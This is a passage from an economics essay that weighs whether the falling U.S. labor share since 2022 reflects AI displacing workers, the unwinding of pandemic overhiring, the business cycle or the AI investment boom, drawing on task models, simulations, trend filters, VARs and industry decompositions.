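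During those two years, output per hour rises 2% a year, employment is flat and profits grow faster than pay. This happens only because the company is using up its surplus labor, but a reader of its accounts could easily conclude that it had found a way to replace workers.

U.S. data from 2022 onward resemble this pattern. Hiring Lab describes employers getting more work out of existing staff, with average weekly hours steady at around 34 for three years. Total factor productivity, the official version of the Solow residual, grew 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% the year before. That slowdown counts somewhat against the view that AI made work much more efficient in 2025. It also counts, less strongly, against the surplus-staff explanation, because measured efficiency also rises when surplus workers get busy.

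The economist Philip Luck tested the two explanations against each other in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022, but the increase came from slower growth in hours, while output grew at about its old pace. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth itself rose from a norm of 3% a year to about 5%. Luck thinks the recent pattern looks more like the recovery after 2009, when hours fell faster than output.

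Luck also found that the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 had the sharpest slowdown in hours afterward. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with the AI model Claude, predicted which industries cut back on hours or which became more productive. When he put surplus staffing and AI exposure into the same regression, only surplus staffing predicted the slowdown.

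This is the best direct evidence for the surplus-staff explanation, but the industry data end in 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks on their own. The test can therefore rule out large effects on whole industries only through that year. In a Kansas City Fed study, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI. But like Luck, they found that AI explains little of the overall pickup, most of which came from a few industries.

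The pandemic productivity swing is even less reliable as a baseline. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, attributes most of it to changes in the composition of the workforce and in how intensively companies used their workers and equipment. When restaurants closed in 2020, for example, many low-paid workers dropped out of the figures, which raised average output per hour although nobody had become more productive. Their absence also raised average pay, so labor's share changed much less than productivity did.

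### How much can surplus staff explain?

Productivity grew 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025 instead of 1.3%, which added up to about 3.3% of extra growth. For surplus labor to explain all of it, employers in 2022 must have been paying for about 3.3% more hours than they needed, or roughly one worker in thirty. That is plausible after the hiring rush, but every further year of fast growth requires a larger starting surplus, which eventually becomes implausible. The alternative is that employers have pushed their remaining staff beyond a normal pace, which can also last only so long.

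Surplus staff may explain why labor's share fell from its pandemic peak, but not why it fell below its earlier level. Working off a surplus should return the share to where it was before the surplus arose, yet the New York Fed economists put it 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, even before most of the fall in 2026. Something else must have lowered it further, whether prices, tariffs, harder work, weaker bargaining power or technology. Using a vector autoregression, Gonzalez (2025) attributes most of the recent decline to demand shocks, meaning changes in spending. That fits a cyclical explanation but is little evidence about 2026.

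White-collar jobs raise the same problem. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers list AI, higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. If the unwinding were the only cause, white-collar employment should have fallen back to the trend and stopped there, but it is now about 4.5% below. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its earlier pace.

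Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, makes a similar comparison for nine large software companies. Their headcount was slightly high relative to revenue in 2022, but the excess was gone by the end of 2023. Two years later, they employed about 185,000 fewer people, or 16%, than the earlier relationship between revenue and headcount implied. The decline clearly went beyond correcting for overhiring. But nine companies in the industry that adopted AI earliest don't represent the whole economy, and revenue can also grow faster than headcount when companies raise prices or sell more of a product that needs few staff.

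The timing of the slowdown suggests the business cycle more than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and that the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet, whose work is described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when interest rates were rising. AI can't have started a decline that began before companies could use it, though it could have prolonged one. Company announcements aren't conclusive, because employers have reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that some layoffs attributed to AI seem to reverse pandemic hiring.

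### What would tell them apart

| Evidence | Employers are working off surplus staff | AI is replacing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Where hours grow slowest | Industries that overhired most | Industries and tasks where companies use AI most |
| When output keeps growing | Hiring picks up once the surplus is gone | Hiring stays weak |
| Labor share, with steady prices | Stops falling near its old level | Keeps falling or stays below it |
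| Output per hour | Growth returns to its earlier pace | Growth stays high where companies use AI |

The second row is the most useful because it doesn't depend on knowing how large the surplus was. A company with too many people can grow without hiring only until it runs out of idle hours, while a company that has automated the work can keep growing without hiring. The test works only when demand is rising, because neither company will hire if sales are flat.

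Both explanations can also apply to the same worker. An employer may keep someone whose tasks AI already does, for the same reasons that it hoards labor in a slump. Hiring and layoffs were both low in September 2026, with monthly hires at 3.4% of payrolls and layoffs at 1% (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Economists at Goldman Sachs expect job losses from AI to appear mainly in a downturn. They point to routine jobs such as clerks and machine operators, whose share of employment fell mainly in downturns (in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and did not recover afterward.

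If they are right, AI displacement could first look like a deeper version of the ordinary layoff lag, and the slump would hide it. Only the recovery would separate the two, because employers who had cut too deeply would have to rehire as sales came back, while those who no longer needed the workers would not.

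## What would AI displacement do to the labor share, and in what order?

If AI takes over work that companies used to pay people to do, labor's share of income should fall. Wages won't necessarily fall too, because the same change makes production cheaper. The signs of displacement don't all appear at once, and their order is one of the few things that could distinguish it from a slump or an investment boom.

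### The task model

Economists usually analyze automation with the task model, which builds on work such as *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). In this model, making a product takes many tasks, such as designing a car, ordering its parts and welding them together. The firm gives each task to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. Automation means machines can now do a task that only people could do before.

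Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. Workers do 60 of them and machines do 40, so labor's share is 60%. Then AI takes over three of the workers' tasks. Labor's share falls to 57%, and the people who did those three tasks crowd into the other 57.

What happens to pay depends on how much more the economy produces. Measured against output prices, hourly pay is the labor share times output per hour, so:

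wage growth ≈ growth of output per hour − percentage fall in the labor share

Economists call the first term the productivity effect and the second the displacement effect. In the example the displacement effect is 5%, since 57 is 5% less than 60. If AI raises output per hour by 8%, wages rise 2.6% even though labor's share has dropped three percentage points. If output per hour rises by only 2%, wages fall 3.1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the second "so-so" because they replace workers without saving much money.

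*Automation* (Restrepo 2023) shows that so-so automation can't hold down the average wage forever if markets are competitive and companies can get all the capital they want at a steady price, because companies keep adding machines until the average wage is higher than before. Workers whose tasks AI takes over still end up with lower real pay if they can't easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. Both conditions are needed because large savings would raise demand for everyone's work, and easy moves would spread the loss over many workers.

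Other models predict slower growth in average wages. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves as companies collect more data. Unless tasks are strong substitutes for one another, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly, and wages stop growing. If output per worker then kept rising, labor's share would keep falling.

Autor and Kausik use historical data and reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that a 1% fall in the U.S. labor share raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The direction of this effect is more plausible than its size, because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour, so the estimate depends on the units used to measure capital. They also assume competition, and would expect wages to fall too if the share fell because companies gained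 market power.

### When does more AI lower the share?

A simpler model leaves out individual tasks and treats AI as a kind of capital that works alongside people. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses this production function:

output = K^α × [H^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is ordinary capital, H is hours of work, A is AI capital and φ is its productivity. The elasticity of substitution σ now measures how easily AI can replace labor. Ordinary capital gets a fixed share α of income, and labor and AI split the rest:

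labor share = (1 − α) × H^ρ / [H^ρ + (φA)^ρ]

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so adding AI raises the second term in the brackets and labor's share falls. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and labor's share rises, because plentiful AI makes scarce human work more valuable. Wages fall only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 when ordinary capital gets a third of income. If σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises wages but still lowers labor's share.

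Yango sets α at 0.33 and σ at 2. AI gets 20.6% of the income that it splits with labor, which leaves labor with about 53% of the total. If the economy then gets 10% more AI while hours and ordinary capital stay the same, output rises 1.4%, wages rise 0.35% and labor's share falls by about half a point. The same formulas give very different results for other values of σ:

| σ | Output | Hourly wage | Labor share |
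|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +1.1 points |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.35% | −0.5 point |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −0.9 point |

The 20.6% comes from the model's settings and is not a measurement. If only 2% of the combined income of AI and labor went to AI, 10% more AI would lower the labor share by about 0.1% instead of 1%.

Nobody knows the right σ for AI. Yango describes σ above 1 as well supported, but the estimates he cites are for capital in general, and most lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with the highest about 1.3. Taken at face value, estimates below 1 imply that AI should raise labor's share.

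The task model suggests why this conclusion would be wrong. An estimate of σ describes how companies respond when the price of machines changes, whereas automation changes which tasks machines can do. Restrepo shows that automating tasks lowers a company's labor share whether σ is above or below 1. Upgrading machines that already do a task, such as replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, displaces nobody, and it raises labor's share if tasks are complements. By the same logic, a better AI model lowers the share only if companies use it for work that people were still doing.

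Evidence from industrial robots fits the task model. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that going from no robots to 10 per thousand workers raised a U.S. industry's value added by 12.5%, cut its employment by about 6% and lowered its labor share by 5 points. These estimates compare industries, and Restrepo finds the effect on the whole economy's labor share harder to predict because automation also raises wages and moves production between companies and industries.

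### What can break the link

Even if AI replaces workers in some jobs, the aggregate share may fall less than one would expect, or not at all.

Cheap AI can make companies grow. If a translation agency halves its prices and gets three times as many orders, it may need more translators to check the results, even though each order takes less of their time. But hiring at companies that adopt AI is weak evidence about employment in the whole economy. If the agency hires 10 people and its competitors lay off 15, a study comparing them would make AI appear to create jobs, despite a net loss of five. Many company-level studies find that adopters expand, but Restrepo warns against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from them.

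New tasks can replace the old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, and in their model it always raises the labor share and the demand for labor. In the example of 100 tasks, labor's share would return to about 60% if people took on seven or eight new ones. But reinstatement isn't guaranteed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of U.S. employment over the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and partly to weaker reinstatement.

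Displaced workers can also move to industries that pay out most of their income as wages. Suppose banks produce $100 million and pay workers $50 million, while home-care agencies produce $50 million and pay $40 million. Labor's share is 90 / 150, or 60%. Then banks use AI to cut $10 million of pay without producing less. If the laid-off workers stay unemployed, the share falls to 80 / 150, or 53.3%. If they instead earn $8 million at home-care agencies, which grow by $10 million, the share is 88 / 160, or 55%.

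Employment then recovers fully, but labor's share recovers only partly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which a fixed workforce moves between private companies and public services. In that model, displacement moves tasks to capital, but the number of people at work never falls. If displaced workers took government jobs, their pay would also drop out of the BLS share but stay in BEA's ratio.

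In poorer countries, displaced workers often move into informal jobs. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, simulated a 1% drop in the price of imported AI in a typical Latin American economy. When AI was a close substitute for formal workers, demand for them fell and the informal sector absorbed them. When AI complemented formal workers, formal employment, wages and investment all grew. The displacement in the first case might not show up in a count of all workers, formal and informal.

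Finally, the people who build and run AI systems may earn much more, which can hide other workers' losses in the aggregate labor share. Their small number limits this effect. U.S. nonfarm businesses produce about $24 trillion a year, so raising labor's share by a tenth of a percentage point would take $24 billion in extra annual compensation, or $1 million each for 24,000 specialists.

### Fewer hires or more layoffs?

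A company that needs fewer workers can lay people off or stop replacing those who leave. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated this choice in a labor market of 300 people and 25 companies, in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. A company lays off a worker when an AI system could do the job and the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing, which is two periods' wages. If AI costs 70% of the wage, the savings are 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 periods' wages, so the company lays the worker off. At 90%, the savings are 1.2 periods' wages, so the company keeps the worker.

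| Cost of AI relative to the wage | Layoffs per run | Rise in unemployment rate | Fall in human employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 4.1 points | 12.2 |
| 80% | 22 | 7.0 points | 20.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 7.5 points | 22.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 9.2 points | 27.7 |

Fewer people lost work when AI was cheaper, because lower costs led companies to create more positions. They created 312 when AI cost 70% as much as a human and 277 when it cost the same. When AI was expensive, companies stayed small, and AI systems took most of the openings because they could apply all the time. Nobody lost a job directly, so all of the displacement came from people who were never hired.

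The rise in unemployment also depended heavily on how much more customers bought when prices fell. When AI cost 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 points if a 1% price cut raised a company's sales by about 1.5%, and by less than one point if it raised them by 4% or more.

Fofanah's simulation holds wages fixed and introduces AI all at once, so its numbers aren't forecasts. But the firing rule doesn't depend on those assumptions. When AI saves only a little, it should affect hiring but not layoffs, and layoffs should follow as it gets cheaper. Even then, 94% of the laid-off workers in the simulation found another job at some point, so a count of layoffs would overstate how many people are permanently out of work.

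The speed of adoption also matters because it affects how many workers are displaced at once. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models adoption as an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Displaced workers have to retrain, and only a limited number can do so at once. In the paper's settings, AI eventually does about 35% of today's work whether adoption is fast or slow. Displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce per year if adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level, and at about 8.7% if it takes 4.4 years. With faster adoption, retraining queues grow, and the sectors that take in retrained workers pay less for a while because so many arrive together.

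As a result, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8% to 26%. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate would understate the damage from rapid displacement. The curve also implies a weak early signal, because when adoption has reached a tenth of its eventual level, workers are losing tasks at only about a third of the peak rate.

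### The investment boom is not displacement

AI can lower labor's share before it replaces anyone, because the industries that supply it pay out little of their income as wages. Suppose the suppliers of chips and computing produce $50 billion with a labor share of 25%, and the rest of the economy produces $950 billion with a share of 55%. The overall share is 53.5%. If the suppliers double in size and nothing else changes, the overall share falls to 52.1%, even though total pay has risen and no worker has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

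The U.S. boom follows this pattern. According to Quartz (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey expects about $6.7 trillion of global data-center investment by 2030, of which $4.3 trillion would go to the developers and makers of chips, servers and other technology and only $600 billion to construction labor. Much of the equipment is imported, so it adds nothing to U.S. output. The U.S. labor share falls because of the money that stays in the country as profit, for example at companies that design chips or rent out computing power.

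ZipRecruiter's *The Unproven Promise of AI* interprets the falling share as a sign of who is gaining from the boom, not of AI replacing workers. The boom probably explains part of the fall, but it would have to be enormous to explain all of it. With a 30-point gap between the suppliers' labor share and everyone else's, the fall of nearly one point in the year to the third quarter of 2026 would require the suppliers to gain about three percentage points of business output, or some $700 billion of value added. McKinsey's $4.3 trillion, spread over five years, is less than $900 billion a year for the whole world, and it measures spending, not growth in U.S. value added.

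The boom is also hard to measure. Deloitte notes that no official statistic tracks business spending on AI, so it uses spending on software and information-processing equipment instead. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed also count research and data-center construction, as *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes.

Profits at AI suppliers can't show whether their customers are cutting staff. Suppose a law firm has $100 million of value added and pays its staff $70 million. It then starts spending $5 million a year on AI from a cloud company, which pays its own workers $1 million of that, while the law firm's sales stay the same.

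| | Law firm's labor share | Both companies' labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying AI | 70.0% | 70% |
| Buys AI and keeps all its staff | 73.7% | 71% |
| Buys AI and cuts $10 million of pay | 63.2% | 61% |

The cloud company earns the same profit in the last two cases. Displacement shows up in the law firm's accounts, where pay falls by more than the AI costs. A company that is only trying out AI has a higher labor share than before, because it pays for the software on top of its staff. Early in adoption, the labor share could therefore rise in industries that buy AI while it falls in industries that sell it.

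The boom's effect on the labor share could last even without any displacement. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) describes a scenario in which a few AI companies dominate the market and their owners collect most of the returns. This would be a lasting shift in the labor share. Better competition policy might reverse it, but retraining workers would not.

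### The order in which signs should appear

Vacancies and junior hiring should fall first, because a company that expects AI to take over some of its work can stop advertising jobs immediately and without paying severance. This hurts people who don't have a job yet, many of whom are young. Barr also notes that AI may copy the skills of young graduates more easily than earlier technologies could. In July 2026, he saw little evidence of displacement across the whole economy but some evidence that young workers were finding it harder to enter certain jobs.

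Employment in exposed jobs falls next, at a pace set by how often people quit. If 2% of a company's programmers leave each month and it replaces only half of them, it has about 11% fewer programmers after a year without layoffs. If AI becomes cheap enough to justify the cost of firing, this step could happen within weeks.

Next, total hours in the industries that use AI should fall relative to output, so output per hour grows faster. This drop is harder to see because most industries employ both exposed and unexposed workers, and a bank that needs fewer analysts may still hire more branch staff. Hours across the whole economy may not fall at all if displaced workers find other jobs.

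Relative wages move later, since most employers adjust pay once a year and rarely cut it. Average pay could even rise at first. If a team has four juniors earning $25 an hour and six seniors earning $45, its average pay is $37. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $40, although nobody got a raise. Pay for new hires, or for the same people over time, would show the loss of demand sooner.

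AI displacement would show up last in the aggregate labor share, because that measure combines exposed workers with everyone else. Suppose exposed workers earn a tenth of all pay and AI cuts their total pay by 10%. If output doesn't change, compensation falls by 1%, and a labor share of 53% falls by about half a point. If the displaced workers earn back half of what they lost in other jobs, without adding to business output, the drop is about a quarter of a point. Ordinary data revisions are that large, while a 10% drop in an occupation's total pay would be easy to see.

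This order isn't certain. In Yango's example, AI lowers labor's share while everyone keeps the same hours and gets a small raise, so there would be no earlier sign in hiring. Instead, growth in output per hour would have to speed up, and output would have to grow faster than pay. The investment boom can also lower the aggregate share before displacement does. But if the share drops sharply while neither exposed jobs nor productivity has changed much, displacement is an unlikely cause.

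### How the pattern differs from a slump

A recession also starts with fewer vacancies and hurts young workers, so these early signs are weak evidence of AI displacement on their own. AI displacement differs from a recession in which jobs it affects, what happens to output and how long the effects last.

| | Ordinary slump | AI displacement | AI investment boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall in most jobs | Fall mainly in exposed jobs | Hold up |
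| Output | Falls or stalls | Holds up or grows | Grows |
| Relative pay in exposed jobs | No lasting change | Falls | Little change, except for AI specialists |
| Where labor's share falls | Across most industries | In industries that use AI | Mostly through the growth of AI suppliers |
| Later in the expansion | Hiring recovers | Hiring in exposed jobs stays weak | Depends on whether investment continues |

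Comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs removes whatever affects both equally, such as a general fall in spending. It doesn't remove shocks that hit exposed jobs harder, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022, because many of these jobs are in software and finance. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs at the same company is fairer, since both face the same interest rates and customers.

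Output is a useful check because job cuts in a slump follow falling sales, but automation can let a company cut jobs while its sales are growing. This check fails if most AI-driven cuts come in a downturn, as Goldman Sachs economists expect. The remaining test is whether jobs exposed to AI are still scarce two or three years into the next expansion, after hiring has recovered elsewhere.

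## Can statistics separate AI's effect from the cycle in the labor share itself?

Economists could wait years to see whether exposed jobs come back in the next expansion. In the meantime, they can try to split the labor share into a lasting trend and a temporary cycle. Even a perfect split would not show that AI caused a lasting fall, and the available methods work worst at the end of a series, where any effect of AI would be.

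### Trend filters

A trend filter draws a smooth line through a series and treats the distance from the line as the cycle. The most common is the Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter. If y is the labor share and g is its trend, the filter picks the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y_t − g_t)² + λ Σ [(g_t − g_{t−1}) − (g_{t−1} − g_{t−2})]²

The left-hand term grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the right-hand term grows when the trend changes slope. λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and when λ is very large, the trend is nearly a straight line.

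Nearly everyone sets λ, the Hodrick-Prescott filter's smoothing parameter, to 1,600 for quarterly data. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton 2016) traces the number to a guess that a large quarterly move is about 5% in the cycle and an eighth of 1% in the trend. The square of that ratio is 1,600. The labor share's cycle is much smaller than 5%. If a large cyclical move were 1% and the guess for the trend stayed the same, λ would be 64. When Hamilton estimated λ from common economic series, the values were around 1 or lower.

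In the middle of a long series, the filter uses both earlier and later quarters to estimate the trend, but at the end it has only earlier ones. Hamilton shows the effect with stock prices. When the data include later years, the filter treats the 2008 crash as a temporary dip around a flat trend, but when they stop in early 2009, it treats much of the crash as permanent.

The same thing would happen to the labor share. Suppose it has been flat for decades, then drops by one point and stays down. Hamilton's formulas imply that the filter would assign only 0.2 point of the drop to the trend in the first quarter, 0.7 by the fourth, and the whole point by the eighth, whether or not the share was about to recover. If the share went back up after two years, rerunning the filter on a much longer series would show the trend only about 0.4 point down in that eighth quarter.

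The filter makes a different error once later data are available. If the fall is permanent, the filter spreads it over the quarters before and after, so the estimated trend is already down almost half a point in the quarter before the fall. An economist looking at the trend line would conclude that the decline began well before its cause. This matters for AI because many arguments about the labor share depend on whether it was falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

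Hamilton's alternative is a regression of the share on its own values from two years earlier:

y_{t+8} = β₀ + β₁y_t + β₂y_{t−1} + β₃y_{t−2} + β₄y_{t−3} + v_{t+8}

The fitted value is the trend. The error v is the cycle, meaning the part of the share that could not have been predicted two years earlier from its own history. If changes in the share are close to unpredictable, the cycle is roughly the change in the share over the past eight quarters.

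In *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment on Hamilton's paper, Moura (2022) objects that this trend reacts to everything two years late. A permanent one-point fall counts entirely as cycle for eight quarters, then moves into the trend all at once. Moura also finds the two-year horizon arbitrary and suggests that one year may suit quarterly data better. For stock prices and consumption, Hamilton's method produced cycles about twice as volatile as the HP filter's, with much the same patterns. Moura concludes that the two filters complement each other.

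The labor share went from about 54.0% in the first quarter of 2026 to 53.4% in the second and 53.0% in the third. If it was on a flat trend before that, the methods divide the one-point fall like this:

| Method | Trend | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| HP filter, λ = 1,600 | 0.3 point | 0.7 point |
| HP filter, λ = 1 | 0.9 point | 0.1 point |
| Change over eight quarters | 0 | 1 point |

These answers come from the same data and differ only because they assume different things about how fast a trend can move. Two quarters of readings are too few to test those assumptions.

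### Adding unemployment

An unobserved-components model starts from equations for the trend and the cycle and estimates both together. Hamilton shows that the HP filter is a special case:

y_t = g_t + c_t

g_t = 2g_{t−1} − g_{t−2} + v_t

Here c is the cycle and v is a random change in the trend's slope. The Kalman filter forecasts the next reading, then divides the forecast error between trend and cycle according to how much each usually moves. In this version the cycle in one quarter is unrelated to the cycle in the next, which is unrealistic because slumps last for several quarters.

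Economists can do better by bringing in a second series that also moves with the cycle, such as unemployment:

labor share = trend + β × slack + noise

unemployment = normal unemployment + slack

Slack is the part of unemployment that will disappear when the economy recovers. Suppose the labor share was 0.4 point lower for every point of slack in past data, and it now falls by 1.5 points while unemployment rises by one point. If the whole rise in unemployment is slack, the model attributes 0.4 point of the fall to the cycle and leaves 1.1 points for the trend and noise.

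But AI could raise unemployment too. If half of the newly unemployed have lost their jobs for good, normal unemployment has risen by half a point, and the cycle explains only 0.2 point of the fall in labor's share. The model has to estimate normal unemployment from the same short stretch of data, so early on it would probably count workers displaced by AI as slack and attribute some of AI's effect to the cycle. The error goes the other way if displaced workers stop looking for jobs, because unemployment doesn't rise.

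The value of β is another weak point, because after 2000 the labor share stopped rebounding late in expansions. A model fitted to pre-2000 data would therefore predict a rebound that a model fitted to later data would not.

In 2026 the labor share fell while unemployment was low. With little slack to explain the fall, a model of this kind would attribute nearly all of it to the trend and noise, including the part that came from oil prices and tariffs. Adding oil prices and tariff revenue to the equations would mean estimating more parameters from little data, since the United States has had few oil shocks and only one recent tariff increase of this size.

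### Break tests

A break test checks whether a series behaves differently after some date. The simplest version compares the averages before and after a date the researcher chooses in advance, and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

A test that compares the labor share's average before and after a given date would report a large break where there is none if the share was already falling. Suppose the share declines by a constant 0.05 point a quarter for 24 years. The average of the last four years is still 2.4 points below the average of the first twenty. The test needs to allow for an existing trend, which brings back the problem of estimating one.

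When the date of a possible break is unknown, economists commonly use the Quandt–Andrews test, which checks a range of dates and picks the one with the strongest evidence of a break. The range usually excludes the first and last 15% of the sample, because a handful of quarters can't establish a new average. In a quarterly series that starts in 1947, a break at the end of 2022 can't be tested until there are 54 later quarters of data, in 2036. If the series starts in 2000, it takes 17 quarters, until early 2027.

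A shorter exclusion period would allow an earlier test but would not add information. The labor share moves slowly, so each quarter's value is usually close to the one before. Given the correlation of 0.78 between neighboring quarters that Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis measured, the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 contain only as much information as two or three independent observations.

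If researchers test for a break in November 2022 because the labor share has since hit a record low, they are picking the date after seeing the data, and the usual significance levels overstate the evidence. A break at that time could also come from higher interest rates or the end of the hiring rush.

### Shocks with the right signs

The vector autoregressions described earlier leave prediction errors that mix together many causes, and economists need extra assumptions to pull the causes apart.

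One common assumption is that, once the variables are put in order, a later one can't affect an earlier one within the same quarter. Tonni (2023), in *Business cycle and factor income shares*, tried both orders with U.S. data on GDP and the labor share. With the labor share first, a rise in the share seemed to reduce GDP. With GDP first, that effect vanished, and a rise in GDP lowered the share at once, but the share rose above its old level after seven quarters. The result therefore depended on the order, which the data can't settle.

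Tonni's alternative is to say in which direction each cause should push each variable. A computer then generates many ways of splitting the prediction errors into causes and keeps the ones that fit. The model uses quarterly data from 2001 to 2019 and requires these signs by the third quarter after a shock:

| | Demand rises | Workers gain bargaining power | Firms lose bargaining power | Automation rises |
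|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | + | | | − |
| Hourly wages | + | + | + | − |
| Consumer prices | + | + | − | − |
| GDP | + | | | + |
| Workers quitting | + | − | | − |

A blank means Tonni left the direction open. Automation and stronger demand both raise GDP, but automation is the one that also lowers hours, pay, prices and quits. Quits fall because workers doubt they could find another job.

After a rise in demand, the labor share dropped immediately because output per hour jumped and real wages didn't. By the third quarter the effect was no longer clearly different from zero, and real wages began to rise significantly after about five quarters. After an automation shock, the share fell and stayed lower. Tonni notes that the initial fall is inevitable, because the sign restrictions used to identify the shock require more output from fewer hours. The later persistence is more informative,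 since the restrictions apply only to the first three quarters.

If that difference holds, an analyst could tell demand from automation by how long a fall in the labor share lasts. One reason for caution is that each of the five equations has 11 numbers to estimate from 76 quarters. Another is the odd result that the labor share fell when workers gained bargaining power. Tonni suggests that employers responded by replacing workers, but it could equally mean that the signs did not isolate bargaining power.

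Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, used the same approach to explain the long decline instead of the cycle. They used data from 1983 to 2018 on GDP, real wages, hours and corporate profits, and imposed the signs 16 quarters after each shock, when short-lived effects should have faded. Their automation shock raises GDP and lowers wages and hours. They found that this shock accounts for at least half of the variation in the labor share at every horizon, and for more than 80% in the short run. Rising markups were the second-largest factor and mattered most after 2009.

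The short-run figure is suspicious because the labor share often rises and falls from one quarter to the next, and companies don't automate and then undo it that quickly. With four variables and four causes, the model has to attribute every movement to those causes. It has no category for a bonus that employers paid early or a pay estimate that was too high, so it probably attributed some of those movements to automation.

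Bergholt and colleagues warn that their labels are only as reliable as the theory behind them. Any other force whose effects have the same signs would also be labeled automation. They name offshoring as a possibility, along with the growth of very large, capital-intensive companies if it pushes wages down.

The method can also make the opposite mistake. In the task model, automation that saves enough money raises wages while it lowers labor's share. That wouldn't count as an automation shock, because the definition requires wages to fall. If AI turned out to be very productive, the method could classify its effect as the result of cheaper and better equipment, and an economist would report that automation had done little.

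Both papers use data that end before generative AI, so neither provides direct evidence on the fall since 2022, but their sign patterns still help interpret 2026. That spring, prices jumped and pay growth slowed. In Tonni's table, this matches a gain in firms' bargaining power, the reverse of the table's third cause, rather than automation, which lowers prices. An oil shock would produce the same signs, but the table has no column for oil.

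The third quarter looks a little more like automation, because output per hour grew faster and pay grew more slowly. But hourly pay still rose faster than output prices, by about 0.9% at an annual rate, whereas both papers imply that automation would hold real wages down.

### Splitting the fall by industry

A decomposition by industry needs no assumptions about trends or shocks. If s is an industry's labor share and w is its share of total output, the overall labor share S is the sum of w × s across industries. The change in S is then:

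ΔS = Σ w̄ × Δs + Σ (s̄ − S̄) × Δw

A bar means the average of the starting and ending values. The left-hand sum is the within-industry part, which comes from changes in the share of income each industry pays to labor. The right-hand sum is the between-industry part, which comes from output moving toward industries with high or low labor shares.

Here is a made-up economy with industries grouped by their relationship to AI:

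| Group | Share of output | Labor share | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | 5% → 8% | 25% → 25% | 0 | −0.88 |
| Industries that use AI heavily | 35% → 34% | 60% → 58% | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| Everyone else | 60% → 58% | 55% → 55% | 0 | −0.01 |
| Total | 100% | 55.25% → 53.62% | −0.69 | −0.94 |

The overall share falls by 1.63 points. More than half of that comes from the growth of AI suppliers and would have happened even if no customer had replaced workers with AI. Only the 0.69-point fall within industries that use AI heavily could be displacement, and higher markups in those industries would produce the same number.

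The New York Fed applied this method to fourteen major sectors for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024, and found that the recent fall in the labor share came from within industries. According to Liberty Street Economics, output moved between sectors unusually fast when the pandemic began, but the shift soon faded. In *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026), Richard Audoly, one of the four economists, said that the share seems to be coming down across all industries.

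Such a widespread fall is evidence against AI displacement as the cause, since displacement should be concentrated where companies use AI most. It is also evidence against the growth of AI suppliers as the cause, at least until 2024. The AI investment boom grew much larger afterward, so repeating the analysis with 2025 and 2026 data could show a larger between-industry part.

Fourteen sectors are also so few that cloud-computing companies are in the same one as newspapers and film studios. If cloud companies grow and newspapers shrink, the sector's labor share falls, and the decomposition counts this as a within-industry change even if no company's labor share has moved. Research on "superstar" firms suggests that this is common. Bergholt and colleagues describe evidence that the aggregate decline came mostly from large, capital-intensive companies taking market share rather than from a broad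 decline inside companies.

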